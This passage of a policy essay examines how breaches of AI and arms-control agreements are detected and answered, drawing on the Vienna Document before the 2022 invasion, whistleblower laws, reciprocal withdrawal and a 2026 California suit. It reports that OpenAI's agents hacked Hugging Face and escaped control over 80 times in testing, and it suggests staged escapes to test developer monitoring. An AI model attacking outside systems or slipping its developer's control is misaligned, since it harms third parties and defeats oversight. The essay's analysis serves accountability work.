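| Date | Baltic states and Belarus | Ukraine and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Lithuania, also for Estonia and Latvia, asks for an explanation | |
| 11 February | Belarus replies that the exercise is below the thresholds and also exempt as a snap exercise | Ukraine asks for an explanation |
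| 13–14 February | Belarus attends a meeting but gives no troop numbers, and Russia stays away | Russia denies any activity that it had to report |
| 15 February | | Russia stays away from the meeting |
| 16 February | Belarus attends the joint session, and Russia stays away | |
| 18 February | | Russia stays away from the joint session |

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, in part from Belarus.

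Accounts differ on whether Russia replied to Ukraine in time. Davis writes that it missed the 48-hour deadline, while the U.S. State Department lists two Russian messages from 13 and 14 February. Both may be right if the messages came slightly late. Either way, the messages contained a denial instead of an explanation.

Russia said it missed the meetings because it had nothing to discuss. Its delegation called its exercises "routine and scheduled" and Ukraine's request groundless, according to TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. Belarus said that it had not been required to notify anyone, that it had invited observers from Latvia and Lithuania anyway, and that more than 150 journalists from 17 countries were accredited to cover the exercise. It also accused the Baltic states of politicising the matter and of deciding on their next step before they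 read its reply.

None of this showed how many soldiers were in Belarus, because journalists on a press tour cannot count an army and the invitation covered only the last three days. The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records that on 16 February Lithuania was still asking questions, including how many troops there were, what their main weapons were and when the Russians would go home. Belarus also claimed that some Russian units were performing tasks outside the exercise, such as guarding the border. This would have reduced the official total, as splitting an exercise does.

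The claim that the exercise was below the threshold was hard to believe even then. In January a Belarusian general had said that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part, and the United States told the meeting that about 30,000 Russian troops had joined them. The snap exemption was also doubtful, because the presidents of Russia and Belarus had agreed on 29 December to hold a joint exercise in February or March, and Putin had announced it.

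The U.S. State Department later estimated the forces from the number of battalion tactical groups, units with a nominal 750 troops, 30 armoured vehicles and 18 artillery pieces each:

| Location | Groups | Troops | Armoured vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Belarus | 19 | 14,250 | 570 | 342 |
| Near Belgorod | 22 | 16,500 | 660 | 396 |
| Crimea | 18 | 13,500 | 540 | 324 |
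| *Size at which notice was due* | | *9,000* | *500* | *250* |

The groups in Crimea would have been exempt from giving notice only if they had less than two-thirds of their normal troops, and those near Belgorod only if they had less than 55%. They would also have had to be short of vehicles and guns. This is strong evidence of a violation, although it came from an opposing government and appeared 14 months after the invasion.

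### Failure or warning

One can argue that the procedure failed, because Ukraine and the Baltic states used every step of it and Russia invaded anyway. Another view is that it worked as a warning, because a state holding an innocent exercise would have given the numbers. Latvia's delegation drew this conclusion at the meeting on 16 February, saying that without concrete answers it had every reason to think Belarus and Russia had "something to hide". Davis similarly holds that the Vienna Document drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it.

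Russia's behavior in April 2021 weakens the second view. It acted in much the same way then, refusing to explain and skipping the meeting, but did not invade that spring. Russia evidently refused to answer questions even when it only wanted to frighten Ukraine, so its absence in February 2022 was weaker evidence of a coming attack than it seems in hindsight. The inspections are better evidence, because Russia accepted one in 2021 and cancelled one in 2022. It blamed the virus for the cancellation, which was a poor excuse given that the virus had not stopped it from moving tens of thousands of soldiers across the country.

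Belarus's conduct also shows that a state can take part without being open, and that its participation can falsely reassure observers. Belarus replied within about two days, attended both meetings and, on 14 February, agreed with Ukraine that each would observe the other's exercises. Ten days later, Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

On balance, the procedure worked as a modest warning. Governments with satellites already knew about the troops, but the requests added public denials that anyone could compare with the photographs, at a time when some leaders still hoped for the best. On 8 February Emmanuel Macron said Putin had personally assured him that Russia would not make the crisis worse. Putin gave up nothing by saying this, and Russia's refusal to admit inspectors or discuss its troops was better evidence of its plans. It would be unrealistic to judge the procedure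 by whether it prevented the invasion, because the joint session could only make recommendations and Russia objected in advance to adopting any decision.

### Evidence a signatory doesn't control

The Baltic states could dismiss Belarus's answers because they had other sources. Satellites and other national technical means work well for monitoring tanks and the largest data centres. They can't show what a training run is for, but people can often explain it.

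*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which defectors or political opponents exposed a government's secret work. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections, and defectors revealed the programme. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed its government's secret nuclear work. The group wanted to overthrow that government and so had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated and found Iran in breach of its obligations. A biased source can still be useful if someone else can check its claims.

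Victims are another source of evidence. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, OpenAI could not have reported the attack promptly, and the delay would be an error, though a serious one for a company that had promised to monitor its models.

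Journalists mostly depend on insiders, as they did when reporting on OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power. Journalists can protect a source's identity and publish without the company's consent. But they usually can't demand documents, and readers can't question an anonymous source.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

The chance that at least one insider reports a violation depends partly on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64% when 50 people know (1 − 0.98^50) and about 10% when five know. As AI systems do more of a developer's research, fewer employees may be in a position to notice a forbidden project.

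California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it a monthly update on what they have done about the report.

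SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices payments for an undeclared data centre, or anyone who goes to a newspaper, would have to rely on more general laws. Reporting a broken voluntary promise may not be protected either, unless breaking it also violates SB 53 or creates the kind of danger the law specifies. The European Union's general whistleblower directive is broader. It covers breaches of the AI Act, protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances protects people who go public.

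Protection from dismissal does not compensate someone for a ruined career, which is one argument for the rewards that Brundage proposes. He models them on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for reports of financial fraud. Ideally the scheme would rarely pay anyone, because companies and governments would expect to be exposed and so would not cheat. Brundage also warns that rewards could encourage people to leak trade secrets or dangerous technology, spread false accusations, or arrange the misconduct they then report, and that people who inform on military projects could be in serious danger.

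The size of the reward is also a problem. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Under SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, and a senior researcher with valuable shares could lose far more than that by speaking out. A percentage of the EU's much larger fines would be more tempting but would also attract more false reports, so such a scheme needs investigators who can check each claim against independent evidence.

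### The resignations of 2026

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were behaving irresponsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling OpenAI's culture "broken", and quoted OpenAI as replying that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

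Both people gave up well-paid jobs, which is good evidence that they meant what they said. Robinson's view carries extra weight because the job must have involved seeing how OpenAI's safety documents were produced. But "broken" describes a culture, so it doesn't show whether the company kept a particular commitment. Neither does a warning about extinction, which could be correct even if both companies had kept every promise.

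A period without resignations is also weak evidence of compliance. Some employees who stay will disagree with the critics, but others may stay for the money or because they hope to improve things from inside. An employee who stays and gives the attorney general a dated record of one skipped test provides better evidence of a breach than one who leaves with a general warning, though the public may not hear about the record for months.

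### Agreeing on the response in advance

The parties to an agreement will find it much harder to define a serious breach after somebody has committed one. Daley recommends settling the definition and the consequences beforehand, with a fast procedure for challenging a suspect and responses that increase by degrees, such as more intrusive inspection or the loss of market access. An AI agreement might have four steps:

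- **An unexplained discrepancy** leads to a written question with a deadline of a few days.
- **A refusal or an inadequate answer** gives the other parties an extra inspection, outside any yearly quota.
- **Confirmation from a second, independent source** suspends a benefit, such as the right to buy advanced chips.
- **A proven and serious violation** releases the other parties from their own limits.

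The second step would have made the most difference in February 2022, when Russia faced no consequence under the rules for staying silent. Russia could still have refused to admit anyone, but another refusal would have looked worse than its absence did. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision, under which a member can request an inspection of another at as little as 12 hours' notice and the other may not refuse, according to Wasil and colleagues.

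Who decides also matters. The IAEA can't punish a state and has to refer serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran. This would not work between the United States and China, because each can veto the council's decisions. The commission that handled disputes under START I, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, resolved them even though every decision needed both sides' consent. Requiring consent works when both sides want the treaty to survive, but it also lets a determined cheat block any decision.

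### California's suit against OpenAI

Companies, unlike states, have to answer to courts. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

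The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict monitoring and secure testing while breaking its own internal policies. If the court accepts this argument, a company that advertises its compliance with a voluntary promise may be liable for deception. The Joint Commitment provides no penalty of its own, but signatories that publicly claim to have honored it might then face some legal risk.

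Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to answer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, has worked constructively with the attorney general, and is being singled out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Both accounts could be partly true. METR's report contained much new information, but OpenAI had set the report's limits, and a company can be open about one incident while withholding a list of the others.

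According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A company that records every incident will look worse than one that doesn't, so this figure doesn't prove that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. Comparing them would require asking every developer the same question, with the same definition of losing control.

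The court has not ruled on these allegations. The suit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. A judge can compel documents and punish a refusal, which no OSCE meeting could do, but a court case is much too slow to stop a training run.

### Withdrawing in return

When states have no court to turn to, they often respond to a breach by suspending their own obligations towards the violator. After Russia stopped carrying out the CFE treaty, the United States and its NATO allies stopped sending Russia notices and figures and stopped receiving its inspectors, but continued to do both for the other members.

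Reciprocal withdrawal from a transparency agreement is fair, but it leaves every party knowing less about the others. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the US government reported in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, and Vladimir Putin responded within weeks by suspending Russia's participation. That June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could still properly check whether the other did.

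The Vienna Document followed the same pattern. In March 2023 Russia announced that it would not share its yearly military figures. In a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia blamed the Czech Republic, which had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had refused to take part in that year's exchange. Russia also accused 29 states of failing to send notices on time. A year later Russia claimed not to have received an American planning document, and the U.S. Mission to the OSCE replied in its *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Cooperation* (2024) that a compact disc had been in the Russians' pigeonhole since December. By then it would have been almost impossible to tell a real error from a pretext.

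In an agreement to slow down AI, reciprocal withdrawal would mean everyone speeds up again. This is a strong threat, but carrying it out destroys the agreement, and one false alarm could trigger it. Suspending a benefit such as chip sales is a better response to most breaches, because it hurts the violator and leaves the inspectors in place.

### Whether detection comes in time

Detection prevents harm only if there is still time to act on it:

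time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

If a forbidden training run lasts 90 days and the operator reports its chip use every three months, the run may be over before anyone reads about it. With weekly logs, the other parties could notice by day 7. Under the European deadlines, they would have a reply by day 9, finish a two-day inspection by about day 13 and hold a joint meeting by day 20, with 70 days of the run left. This assumes that the operator cooperates and that the inspectors know about the chips, since a secret cluster would send no logs.

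Daley argues that discovering a training run after the model has been trained and copied comes too late to warn the other side, and recommends continuous checks during training. This is right for a state that fears a sudden lead, but late discovery can still be useful. Opponents exposed Iran's nuclear programme several years after it began, but Iran had not yet built a weapon, so inspections and sanctions could still help prevent one. Similarly, a government could forbid a company to deploy an illegally trained model or use it for further research, if it could find all the copies.

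Some harms happen too fast for any procedure between governments to stop. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, less time than the Vienna Document allows for a question, a reply and a first meeting. Only the developer's monitoring could have stopped it, and outsiders can check that monitoring beforehand, for instance by staging an escape and timing the company's response.

Late detection can also deter cheating if the penalty outweighs the gain. California's maximum fine would not deter a company that expected to earn billions from a six-month lead, even if the company were certain to be caught. If a state expected a lasting advantage, its rival might be unable to deter it with any later penalty, so an agreement with that state would have to rely on catching the training run before it finished.
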